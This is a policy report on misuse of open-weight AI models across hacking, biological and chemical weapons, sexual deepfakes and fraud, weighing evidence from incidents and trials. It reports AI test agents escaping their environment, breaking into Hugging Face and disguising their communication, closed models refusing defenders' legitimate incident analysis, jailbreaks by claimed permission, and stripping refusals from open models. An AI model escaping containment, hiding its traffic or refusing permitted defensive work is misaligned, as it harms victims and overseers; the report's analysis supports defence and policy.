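In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that attackers had emailed malware called LAMEHUG to government officials. The malware sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned, which collected system details and documents. CERT-UA attributed the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. This is good evidence that a state group used an open-weight model, but weak evidence that the model made the attackers more capable, because an ordinary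 script could have collected the same information. The malware also accessed the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, so Hugging Face could have blocked that access.

A month later, researchers at the security company ESET found PromptLock, ransomware that used a local copy of gpt-oss to write its scripts. It showed that the method could work, but it was not a criminal attack. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* explains that academics had built it for a study.

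In other cases, it is less certain that the attacker used an open-weight model. Biasini describes a Spanish-speaking hacker who was looking for flaws in small apps that run inside Telegram. When the first model refused to help, he switched to an "uncensored" one. His agent then copied a database with more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records. Biasini does not name the second model. It was probably an altered open-weight model, since providers of closed models don't knowingly offer ordinary customers models without refusals, but it could have been a resold, jailbroken closed model.

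Sellers think hackers will buy AI tools. Cisco Talos found an uncensored model called OnionGPT on a hacking forum, and *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) mentions Xanthorox AI, which appeared on darknet forums in early 2025 as an attack tool for private servers. These offers don't show which models the products are built on or whether buyers have used them to break into anything.

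Attackers who lack the hardware to run a large model can hijack one that someone else is running. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes how the security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The operators of an attack agent sent the honeypot their complete instructions. The agent was to use whatever model it reached to find victims, steal from them and install cryptocurrency-mining software, working for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The owner of a hijacked model pays for the computing, while the operators stay anonymous and avoid account bans.

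Such attackers look for self-hosted models, which are mostly open-weight, and for gateways to companies' paid accounts with closed providers. The honeypot received more than 127,000 outside requests, but most came from people probing for a way in. Symantec therefore has firm evidence of an attempt to hijack models, but it did not observe the agent using a hijacked open-weight model to attack anyone.

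Of these cases, only LAMEHUG connects a named open-weight model to an attack on real targets. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because investigators depend on attackers' mistakes or on a host that can see the requests. Someone who runs a model on a private server leaves very little evidence that could identify it. In July 2026, Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 of its attacker's actions but could not tell at first whether they came from a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one.

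### What closed access prevents and reveals

Many people misuse closed models for hacking. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of them used Claude to build offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). States use closed models too. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group's operation, which the company detected in September 2025.

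Refusals often did little to stop the hackers in the Talos logs. Many told the model that they had permission, and it complied. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) notes that the hackers used mostly closed models, but Talos collected the logs from programs such as Claude Code and Gemini, which normally connect to closed models. Its sample would have missed most people who ran a model locally, so it doesn't show that hackers in general prefer closed models.

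Closed providers can still investigate misuse that their models fail to refuse. Anthropic reconstructed the operations described in its September report, banned accounts and shared what it knew with the authorities. Its response came late for some victims. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, which made the traffic look as if it came from the keys' owners. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks.

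The safeguards on newer closed models may be better. Anthropic reported finding no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos during the eight months it reviewed, but this covers only misuse that its staff detected, and few people had access to Mythos. In Anthropic's tests, the open model GLM-5.3 took part in harmful work 64 per cent of the time when testers presented the task as a fictional security exercise, while Claude with its safeguards on never did under the same conditions.

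Anthropic weakened the refusals in a copy of GLM-5.3, and the altered model took part in the harmful tasks every time. ITmedia puts the cost of making it at about 2,200 hours of processor time, or $4,400. At that price, a criminal group has little reason to use a closed provider that refuses its requests and might report it. If safeguards on closed models keep improving, more attackers are likely to switch to open models, even if most now use closed ones.

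### How Hugging Face used an open model

Closed models carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a hacking benchmark. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the filters it uses in its public products. The models escaped from the test environment through an unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the benchmark's solutions.

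An AI system that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts helped uncover the intrusion, but it might have done so sooner. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* notes that several security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but nobody connected those signs at the time.

The responders then had to interpret thousands of recorded actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the material included real attack commands and malicious code. noze identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 and ran a compressed version on its own servers.

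The attacking agents had disguised much of their communication. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's account of using open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, to decipher most of it. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only about a quarter as many stolen secrets as the team found after decoding the traffic. If the team had stopped there, it might have left many stolen passwords and keys in use. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days, without any of the credentials in the logs leaving its own systems.

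GLM-5.2 was weaker than the models behind the attack but good enough for this job. Explaining a recorded attack is probably easier than inventing one, so a defender doesn't always need a model as capable as the attacker's. Finding a flaw before the attacker does is harder, and the incident shows much less about whether an open model could do that.

Hugging Face has an interest in the story because its business depends on open models, but its conclusion was modest. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, went further and argued, as quoted by Forlini, that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway.

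That conclusion overlooks how the attack began. Safeguards hindered the defenders, but OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards on the models that broke in. OpenAI claims in its technical report that its production system would have recognised the attack as unsafe. OpenAI has an interest in making this claim, but if it is true, the incident shows that safeguards can prevent attacks as well as hinder defenders.

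### Vetted access to closed models

Some closed providers run programmes that check who a customer is and then relax refusals for security work. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, after the attack. If Hugging Face had been in such a programme earlier, its responders might have avoided the refusals and used stronger models than GLM-5.2.

Membership would have left some problems unsolved. PromptArmor, a security vendor, notes that these programmes often cover only some of a provider's models and may exclude the newest. Defenders still have to send their evidence, including any passwords the attacker stole, to another company. They also depend on the provider to keep the service running and their account open during an emergency.

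Rob T. Lee of SANS, a security training organisation, co-wrote a review of the incident. He advises companies to test an open-weight model for this work before they need it, because "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." This is sensible for a company with suitable servers and staff. A reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a much smaller Qwen model would have been enough for organisations without them. The incident doesn't show whether it would, because Hugging Face had the hardware to run a large one.

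Attackers can also try to steal vetted access. Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes. The criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. If one had worked, Anthropic could at least have closed the account.

Defenders who can afford both closed and open-weight models have good reason to use both. The strongest closed models are most useful for finding flaws in a company's own software, which can be done in advance. A local open-weight model is more useful during an incident, when the data is sensitive and a model's refusal to help would delay the response.

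### Which side gains more

Attackers and defenders can download the same weights, but they don't benefit equally, because an attacker can tolerate far more failure. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face failed, but the rest were enough to break in. A defender has to check each warning, write a fix and install it without breaking anything. De Gregorio warns that false alarms from defensive AI can overwhelm the people who respond to them.

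Defenders also have advantages. They can give a model their source code, complete logs and permission to test every system they run. They can fix a flaw permanently, which wastes the attacker's work on it. How much these advantages help depends largely on who installs the fixes. A browser maker or cloud company can use a model to find a flaw, then fix it and protect almost all its users within days. When customers have to install the update themselves, publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was while some customers are still unprotected. GLM-5.3 has already built attacks on Firefox from public security fixes.

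Large defenders have an advantage over small ones because they can afford more computing power. Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and a bank could pay to have a model examine all its code. A clinic with one part-time technician can do neither, though it could buy protection from a security company that spreads the cost over many customers. Criminals need much less money of their own if they use hijacked models or stolen API keys to run their attacks.

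Some of the best defences need little or no AI. Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the agents gained administrator control over several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours, partly because someone had mistakenly given a shared account full administrator rights. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends familiar remedies, such as giving each account only the access it needs and making credentials expire quickly. These measures work against both human attackers and AI agents.

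Decoys may work particularly well against agents, which Lee says cannot easily tell real credentials and systems from fake ones. Symantec's honeypot supports this, since the operators sent all their instructions to a machine set up to look like a model. Lee also reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its staff couldn't distinguish harmless benchmark code from real malware. An organisation without such copies would have had to examine the suspicious files one by one or risk leaving the attacker in its systems.

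Organisations that update quickly, keep good logs and can run or rent a capable model probably gain at least as much from open models as their attackers do. Those that update slowly and have no security staff probably lose, because attacks that take little effort make them worthwhile targets and they can do little with a list of flaws in their own systems. Old equipment is in the worst position, because if the manufacturer has stopped issuing fixes, a model that finds a new flaw helps the attacker immediately, while the owner can only isolate the machine or replace it.

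## Biological and chemical misuse

A hacker can carry out a whole attack from a computer, but someone making a biological or chemical weapon also has to work with physical materials. A language model can do less of that physical work, so tests of how much it helps have to include people in laboratories. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened and that the most serious warnings are based on limited evidence.

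*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by the Belfer Center in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. Stephen Casper, who also led the review of open-weight safeguards, and his co-authors make nine predictions that events could prove wrong. Such predictions are useful because no real case has yet tested either side of the debate.

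### The barriers a model might lower

Making a biological or chemical weapon takes knowledge, a workable plan, practical skill, materials and equipment. Much of the knowledge is already on the internet, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that a model lets a novice find it and put it in context faster than a search engine does. Models also help with planning. Olvera grants in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that they can connect ideas from different disciplines faster than any literature search.

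Practical skill is harder to get from a model because much of it is tacit knowledge, which people usually acquire only by working in a laboratory. Models can supply some of this knowledge, for example by suggesting from a photo why an experiment failed, but the user still has to do the work by hand. A model also can't supply regulated materials or a working laboratory.

Lack of motive is also a barrier. Most people have no wish to commit terrorism, and Transformer notes that those who do rarely have the expertise. Anthropic's Dario Amodei fears that AI will give malicious people of average ability the expertise they lack.

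The same barriers apply to chemical weapons, but testers have paid less attention to them, so most of the evidence concerns biology.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Asking volunteers to build a weapon might break national law or a treaty, even in a study of assistance from AI such as a large language model (LLM), so researchers usually test harmless work that needs similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind.

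From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a Massachusetts lab for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own methods and pick the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

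The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the model group (5.2 per cent) managed all three, against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates is

(4/77) / (5/76) ≈ 0.79,

with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data therefore fit a model that cuts the chance of success by three quarters, and they also fit one that more than doubles it. Two more successes would have put the model group ahead.

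The team had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records and 47 experts in biosecurity or virology. These forecasters also overestimated the novices, expecting success rates of 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them. The fact that informed people made this mistake is some evidence that laboratory work is a serious barrier.

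Models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the model group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The model group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together, allowing for differences in difficulty and in people's skill, and estimated that AI assistance makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than a planned comparison, but it draws on much more than nine successes.

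### Applying the result to newer models

How reassuring the trial is about later models depends on why its participants failed. A more capable model would help little if they lacked only manual skill, but the models in the trial also made mistakes. They often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA assembly task. The research groups SecureBio and RAND later read the participants' transcripts and found frequent incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Developers can train models to make fewer such errors, so this part of the barrier may already be lower.

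Participants also struggled to use the models effectively. METR (2026), whose staff helped run the trial, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The novices had access to o3, yet 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

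Novices using AI models also scored lower than the models alone on a written test. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on portions of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, leading experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with models scored 28 per cent, and the latest models working alone scored 55 to 61 per cent. Software that asked novices the right questions and checked each step might therefore help them considerably, even without a better model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

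*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human trials published since 2023. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. These are some of the biological ones:

| Year | Work tested | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Planning, with or without a model | 15 teams | No significant difference |
| 2025 | Laboratory work (Anthropic) | 8 | No evidence of uplift |
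| 2025 | Laboratory pilot | 10 | Trend in favour of the model group |
| 2026 | Biology tasks on a computer | 57 | Novices with models 4.16 times as accurate |
| 2026 | Laboratory work (Hong and colleagues) | 153 | No significant difference in completion, modest help on the way |

The two trials from 2026 used models of the same generation, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, so the large gap between the trials' results probably comes from the different kinds of work they tested. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical experiments.

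Newer models have been tested only in a small trial. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how novices wrote a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either an early version of Reflection's Beam model or the open-weight Kimi K3. Graders checked each plan for 14 features it would need to succeed in a laboratory, but nobody tested the plans. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial is too weak to support that conclusion, because Reflection concedes that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, and comparing two models cannot by itself show that neither helps. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but no laboratory result for the models of late 2026 seems to be public.

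### Developers' thresholds and the lag

In 2025 three closed developers added protections to new models, including stronger filters, because of uncertainty about the models' biological and chemical risks. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which it had not applied to any earlier model. OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability, its label for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk. Anthropic and OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that their models had crossed a dangerous threshold, but could not rule it out.

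By January 2026 the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Similar overall scores don't prove equal skill in biology, where the lag could be longer or shorter. But a downloaded copy of Kimi K2.5 has no equivalent of the filters around GPT-5. If OpenAI was right that GPT-5 needed those filters, open models have carried a risk since early 2026 that a closed developer would not accept in its own service.

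The laboratory trial helps to judge how large that risk is. Its participants could use Claude Opus 4 throughout and GPT-5 for the last two weeks, without filters, so the modest result is better evidence about the open models of early 2026 than about the strongest closed models at the end of the year. The trial didn't cover a model retrained for biology. OpenAI's test of a retrained gpt-oss doesn't fill that gap, because gpt-oss is much weaker than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

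The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have training. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether AI mainly enables novices or makes experts more efficient. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and already has the manual skill that the volunteers lacked. Far fewer people have this training, so it is less likely that one of them is malicious, but each could do more than a novice with the same model.

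### Models that design biology

Biological design models learn from data such as genomes or protein structures and generate new sequences or molecules. They help researchers develop medicines and predict how pathogens will behave. Many are far smaller than leading language models, and most are open-weight.

Evo, a family of AI models, can design whole genomes. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute turned 16 of its designs into working viruses that infect and kill bacteria. These viruses don't infect people, and bacterial viruses have medical uses. But the result shows that a model can design a complete, working virus. Bengio and colleagues call this the first generative design on the scale of a genome.

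Designs often fail, so users need a laboratory to find the ones that work. For now this favours people with expertise. General-purpose agents can operate some of these tools through a chat interface, which makes them easier for non-experts to use, but there is little research on how much difference this makes. In an early chemical demonstration, researchers made trivial changes to a tool meant to make molecules less toxic and used it to make them more toxic.

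Access to biological AI tools varies widely. Google DeepMind restricts its protein designer AlphaProteo to selected researchers. In one survey cited by Bengio and colleagues, 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source, so about 14 per cent of the highest-performing tools were both. In another survey, only 3 per cent of 375 tools had any safeguards.

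Some developers of biological design models leave pathogen data out of training, much as O'Brien and colleagues filtered the text for their language models. Bengio and colleagues report that many safeguards in this field have not been thoroughly tested and that users can remove them from open-weight models. Leaving data out works only as long as nobody with the weights can retrain the model on the missing data, and retraining a small model costs little. The favourable results for filtered language models therefore can't be assumed to hold for design models without separate tests.

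### Whether biology favours the attacker

In Anthropic's July position statement, Amodei doubts that the common argument for open models, that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, holds in biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic-scale weapon using widely available materials. Unlike a software update, a countermeasure would take years to develop and deliver to a whole population, even in the best case. His example of the best case is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines.

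Better models would shorten some of this delay, since they can help design vaccines and drugs. They would help less with clinical trials, manufacturing and distribution, so giving both sides the same model could still help the attacker more. Amodei doesn't claim to have proved this, and wants testing before release to settle such questions.

Olvera's reply is that an attacker rarely gets far enough for the defenders' delay to matter. A project with *n* steps that must all work succeeds with probability

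P = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

With seven steps and a 50 per cent chance of success at each, the probability of completing them all is 0.8 per cent. If a model guaranteed success at two of the steps, that probability would rise only to about 3 per cent. Olvera argues that most of the difficult steps are physical and that a model can't help much with them.

If a model instead helps a little at every step, making each of the seven 1.4 times as likely to succeed (close to the central estimate from the laboratory trial), the same formula puts P at about 8 per cent, roughly ten times as high. The trial provides no evidence that help would be so even, and no such jump appeared across its three core tasks. But modest help at each step could still have a large effect overall. People can also repeat a failed step, so a long project is more likely to succeed than simple multiplication implies.

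Hands-on work may not remain a bottleneck either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes systems that already plan experiments and carry them out with laboratory machines. How much this helps an attacker depends on who can use such machines and whether their owners check the work.

Defenders can offset some of the delay by preparing before they know which pathogen to expect. Bengio and colleagues list cleaner indoor air, drugs that work against many viruses, and better disease surveillance. Open models can help because a detection tool is more useful in a remote clinic if it runs without an internet connection. Radical Numerics, a company, says it has built such a tool for both natural and AI-engineered pathogens. In the autumn of 2026, Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. These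 measures would also help against natural epidemics, so they are worth paying for even if AI adds little to the threat.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Another reply to Amodei is that society can control materials even when it can't control models. Biologists routinely order DNA from companies that make it to order. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with a database of dangerous sequences. If they find a match, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. The check is the same whether the customer took advice from a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

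The effectiveness of screening DNA orders still depends partly on which AI models exist. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier, warns that databases of known threats become less reliable when AI can redesign a sequence and keep its harmful function. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have beaten the median human expert on a test of evading screening. Screening is therefore a good safeguard against misuse of language models that act as advisers, but a weaker one against misuse of design models unless the screening software improves with them. It also does not address chemical weapons, which need other controls on materials.

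In the United States, screening was voluntary until recently. Gammack calls it largely an honour system, in which companies that skip the checks can win orders away from those that screen. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy with penalties. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties. Federally funded life-science researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also use screening software checked by NIST, the US standards institute, which will test them with simulated orders. Desktop DNA printers may run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. After a violation,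 a researcher can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years.

The policy doesn't bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. Some suppliers may screen everyone anyway, but those that serve only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Drew Endy of Stanford says that moving from voluntary to verified screening is real progress, but he doubts that NIST will get the money it needs to do so much work in so little time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out in the same article that the rules don't apply outside the US and that synthetic DNA isn't the only route to a dangerous pathogen.

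Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole US market. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of US DNA manufacturers signed FAI's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The suppliers' support is more significant than the AI companies', because most of the cost falls on suppliers and their customers and little on AI companies. Suppliers probably support a rule for everyone because careless competitors can undercut them under the current honour system. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She thinks that foreign suppliers may adopt US standards to keep access to US customers.

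Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also helped pay for the laboratory trial, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the second figure applied only to the suppliers that screen, about 72 per cent of all suppliers would meet both goals. Because that would still leave gaps, Sentinel Bio also wants to keep malicious buyers from learning which suppliers have weak checks.

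The US policy takes full effect in October 2027. If open models trail closed ones in biology by four to seven months, as the UK AI Security Institute found they do in hacking, a closed model released in November 2026 would have an open-weight counterpart between March and June 2027. If a current closed model turns out to be able to give novices serious help, its open equivalent could arrive several months before the new rules fully apply even to federally funded laboratories.

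## Sexual imagery, fraud and unlabelled synthetic content

Offenders already make large numbers of sexual deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images or videos of real people. They can do this on ordinary computers and without frontier capabilities, whereas the biological risk depends largely on what future models will be able to do. Some deepfakes show adults who never consented, which researchers call non-consensual intimate imagery, and others show the sexual abuse of children.

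### Why offenders run models privately

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes downloadable models as offenders' preferred tool. When a model runs on a private machine, no filter checks the request, no company keeps a log, and there is no account to ban. The charity's analysts have seen offenders on dark web forums warn each other against cloud services, whose operators might trace the activity to a person. Some forums ban members who try to use these services.

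Those forums attract people who care about anonymity, so offenders in general probably care about it less than forum users do. A teenager who uses a phone app to undress a photo of a classmate may never think about logs. In South Korea, where fake sexual images spread through more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions in 2024, over 80 per cent of the people police eventually arrested were teenagers. It is unclear which models produced those images.

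Privacy may also affect how many people offend. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff argue in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) that people are more likely to offend where they see little risk of enforcement, and that a downloaded model creates such a place at home. This is a theory, and nobody has measured the size of the effect.

Users can also fine-tune an open-weight model to depict a particular child. In December 2025 the IWF examined a dark web forum that offered 202 custom models, including some trained on images of known victims. One survivor, whom the IWF calls Olivia, is now in her twenties. Offenders have shared free models trained on pictures of the abuse she suffered between the ages of three and eight.

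Olivia's case contradicts the claim some people make that synthetic material has no victim. The charity knows of no evidence that synthetic material reduces offending, though some claim it could replace real abuse material for those who would otherwise seek it out. The charity cites a Finnish survey in which 37 per cent of 5,171 respondents reported seeking contact with a child after viewing abuse material. The survey wasn't limited to AI images and can't show that viewing caused the contact, but it doesn't support the idea that synthetic material is a safe substitute.

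### What the counts show

IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives totals for 2024 and 2025, from which the number of still images can be calculated by subtraction. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports the IWF's latest count, which covers only still images.

| Period | AI still images | AI videos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6,994 | 13 | 7,007 |
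| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 | 8,029 |
| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | not in the published count | – |

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found more than 260 times as many AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 as in 2024, but about a third fewer still images, so the total grew by a seventh. IWF analysts believe some offenders switched from stills to video after developers released several open-weight video models that year. The charity says the releases may have contributed to the switch, but it doesn't record which model made each item. Its counts also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports.

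The 2026 rise in AI still images looks steepest when compared with 2025, a low year, but analysts found about 90 per cent as many in six months of 2026 as in all of 2024. AI images made up only 1 per cent of the 449,298 abuse images recorded in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Of the AI videos, 65 per cent were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of other criminal videos.

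Children are also reporting more fake nude or sexual images of themselves. A British helpline received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. The reports include images made with ordinary photo editing, and not every image met the legal definition of abuse material.

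*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and Europol. The center received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023, though these also cover grooming guides and other forms of exploitation. In early 2025, Europol reported dozens of arrests connected to an online community with hundreds of members who shared AI-generated abuse material.

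All these figures concern AI in general, but *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) provides evidence about open models in particular. It examined an online community that makes sexual deepfakes and found that one family of open-weight models accounted for 61.0 per cent of the videos of celebrities and 70.7 per cent of those of other people. The study covers only one community, but its finding fits the earlier review by Casper and colleagues, which describes modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material. Such tools can animate a single photograph, so offenders no longer need large collections of pictures, which exist mainly for famous people.

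### How developers' choices shaped the abuse

OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 as a closed service in April 2022. The company had filtered explicit images out of the training data, and it blocked explicit requests and suspended suspicious accounts. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used the service at scale to make sexual images of particular people. In August 2022, another developer published an open-weight generator trained on web data that included pornography and some child abuse material. Anyone who downloaded it could switch off its filter, and modified versions became leading tools for sexual deepfakes.

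The two releases differed in both training data and openness, so comparing them can't show which mattered more. The second developer's later models help isolate the effect of training data, because all of them had open weights. The developer filtered adult images out of the training data for its second generation, then appears to have reversed that decision for the third. On the main site for sharing such models, Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 adult versions of the first generation, 186 of the second and 19,015 of the third.

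The drop to 186 overstates the filter's effect, because people also made far fewer ordinary versions of the second generation. For every 100 ordinary versions, there were 49 adult ones in the first generation, 20 in the second and 69 in the third, so filtering coincided with a fall of more than half in this ratio. However, some users disliked the second generation because of the filter, so the filter may have caused part of its general unpopularity. That would also explain why a developer competing for users might stop filtering.

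Kamachee and colleagues found a similar concentration in video. They searched three ordinary and three adult discussion forums for ten popular families of open-weight video models. Two families accounted for 86 per cent of the results on the adult forums and 40 per cent on the ordinary ones. The team used all adult content as a proxy for non-consensual imagery, though much of it may not depict real people. The counts are therefore better evidence of which models people adapt for sexual content than of how much abuse occurs.

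The developer of one of these two families had reported filtering its training data, but only in one sentence that did not explain the method. None of the ten developers reported testing whether fine-tuning could make its model produce sexual imagery, and only one replied when the team asked for more information. The team read only English-language reports, so it may have missed some safeguards.

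Closed access alone doesn't prevent sexual image abuse. In late December 2025, people misused an image-editing feature in one company's closed service to produce up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. Unlike an open-weight developer, though, the company could change the feature for every user.

### Watermarks and labels

A provider can mark synthetic content such as an image with a visible label, a record of its origin attached to the file, or a watermark, which is a pattern that software can detect but people don't notice. A closed service adds these marks itself, but someone who runs an open-weight model privately can leave them out.

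A developer could instead train the model to produce watermarked output directly. Tse and colleagues point out that users can remove this kind of mark too, by fine-tuning the model, editing its weights or changing how the software generates the output. A law requiring the original developer to add a mark therefore can't ensure that other people's copies of the model still produce it.

Labels remain useful for content from people who have no wish to deceive. Suppose a share *s* of the images online is synthetic, and a fraction *f* of those carries a label. The probability that an unlabelled image is synthetic is

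*s*(1 − *f*) / (1 − *sf*).

If a fifth of images are synthetic and 90 per cent of those carry labels, the probability that an unlabelled image is synthetic falls from 20 per cent to about 2.4 per cent. But this is an average over all unlabelled images, and a fraudster will choose a model that adds no label. Widespread labelling could even help fraudsters if people learn to trust images without labels.

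Missing labels also make it easier to dispute genuine evidence in court. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes a "deepfake defence", in which an offender claims that real evidence of abuse was generated by an AI model. The absence of a watermark can't refute this claim, because a privately run model need not add one. A reliable record of a genuine photo's origin would be more useful, and people who want a photo to be believed have good reason to keep that record intact.

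The EU requires providers to mark synthetic content. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Separate duties to disclose deepfakes took effect in August, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. These rules should increase labelling by companies that operate openly in Europe, but they will do little to stop people from deliberately removing the marks.

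### Fraud, impersonation and political manipulation

Tse and colleagues argue that unlabelled output makes phishing and disinformation harder to recognise and large campaigns cheaper to run, but they don't measure how much fraud or political manipulation involves open models. The evidence for these uses is much weaker than for sexual imagery, where researchers have traced large numbers of videos to particular open-weight models.

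Open weights probably add more risk for some types of deception than for others. A phishing email can look like an ordinary business letter, so a closed model may write it without detecting its purpose. The main advantage of an open model to the sender is that no provider can ban them for generating thousands. A closed voice-cloning service could ask for proof that the speaker consented and keep records that help police find the customer, but someone who runs an open model on their own machine avoids both.

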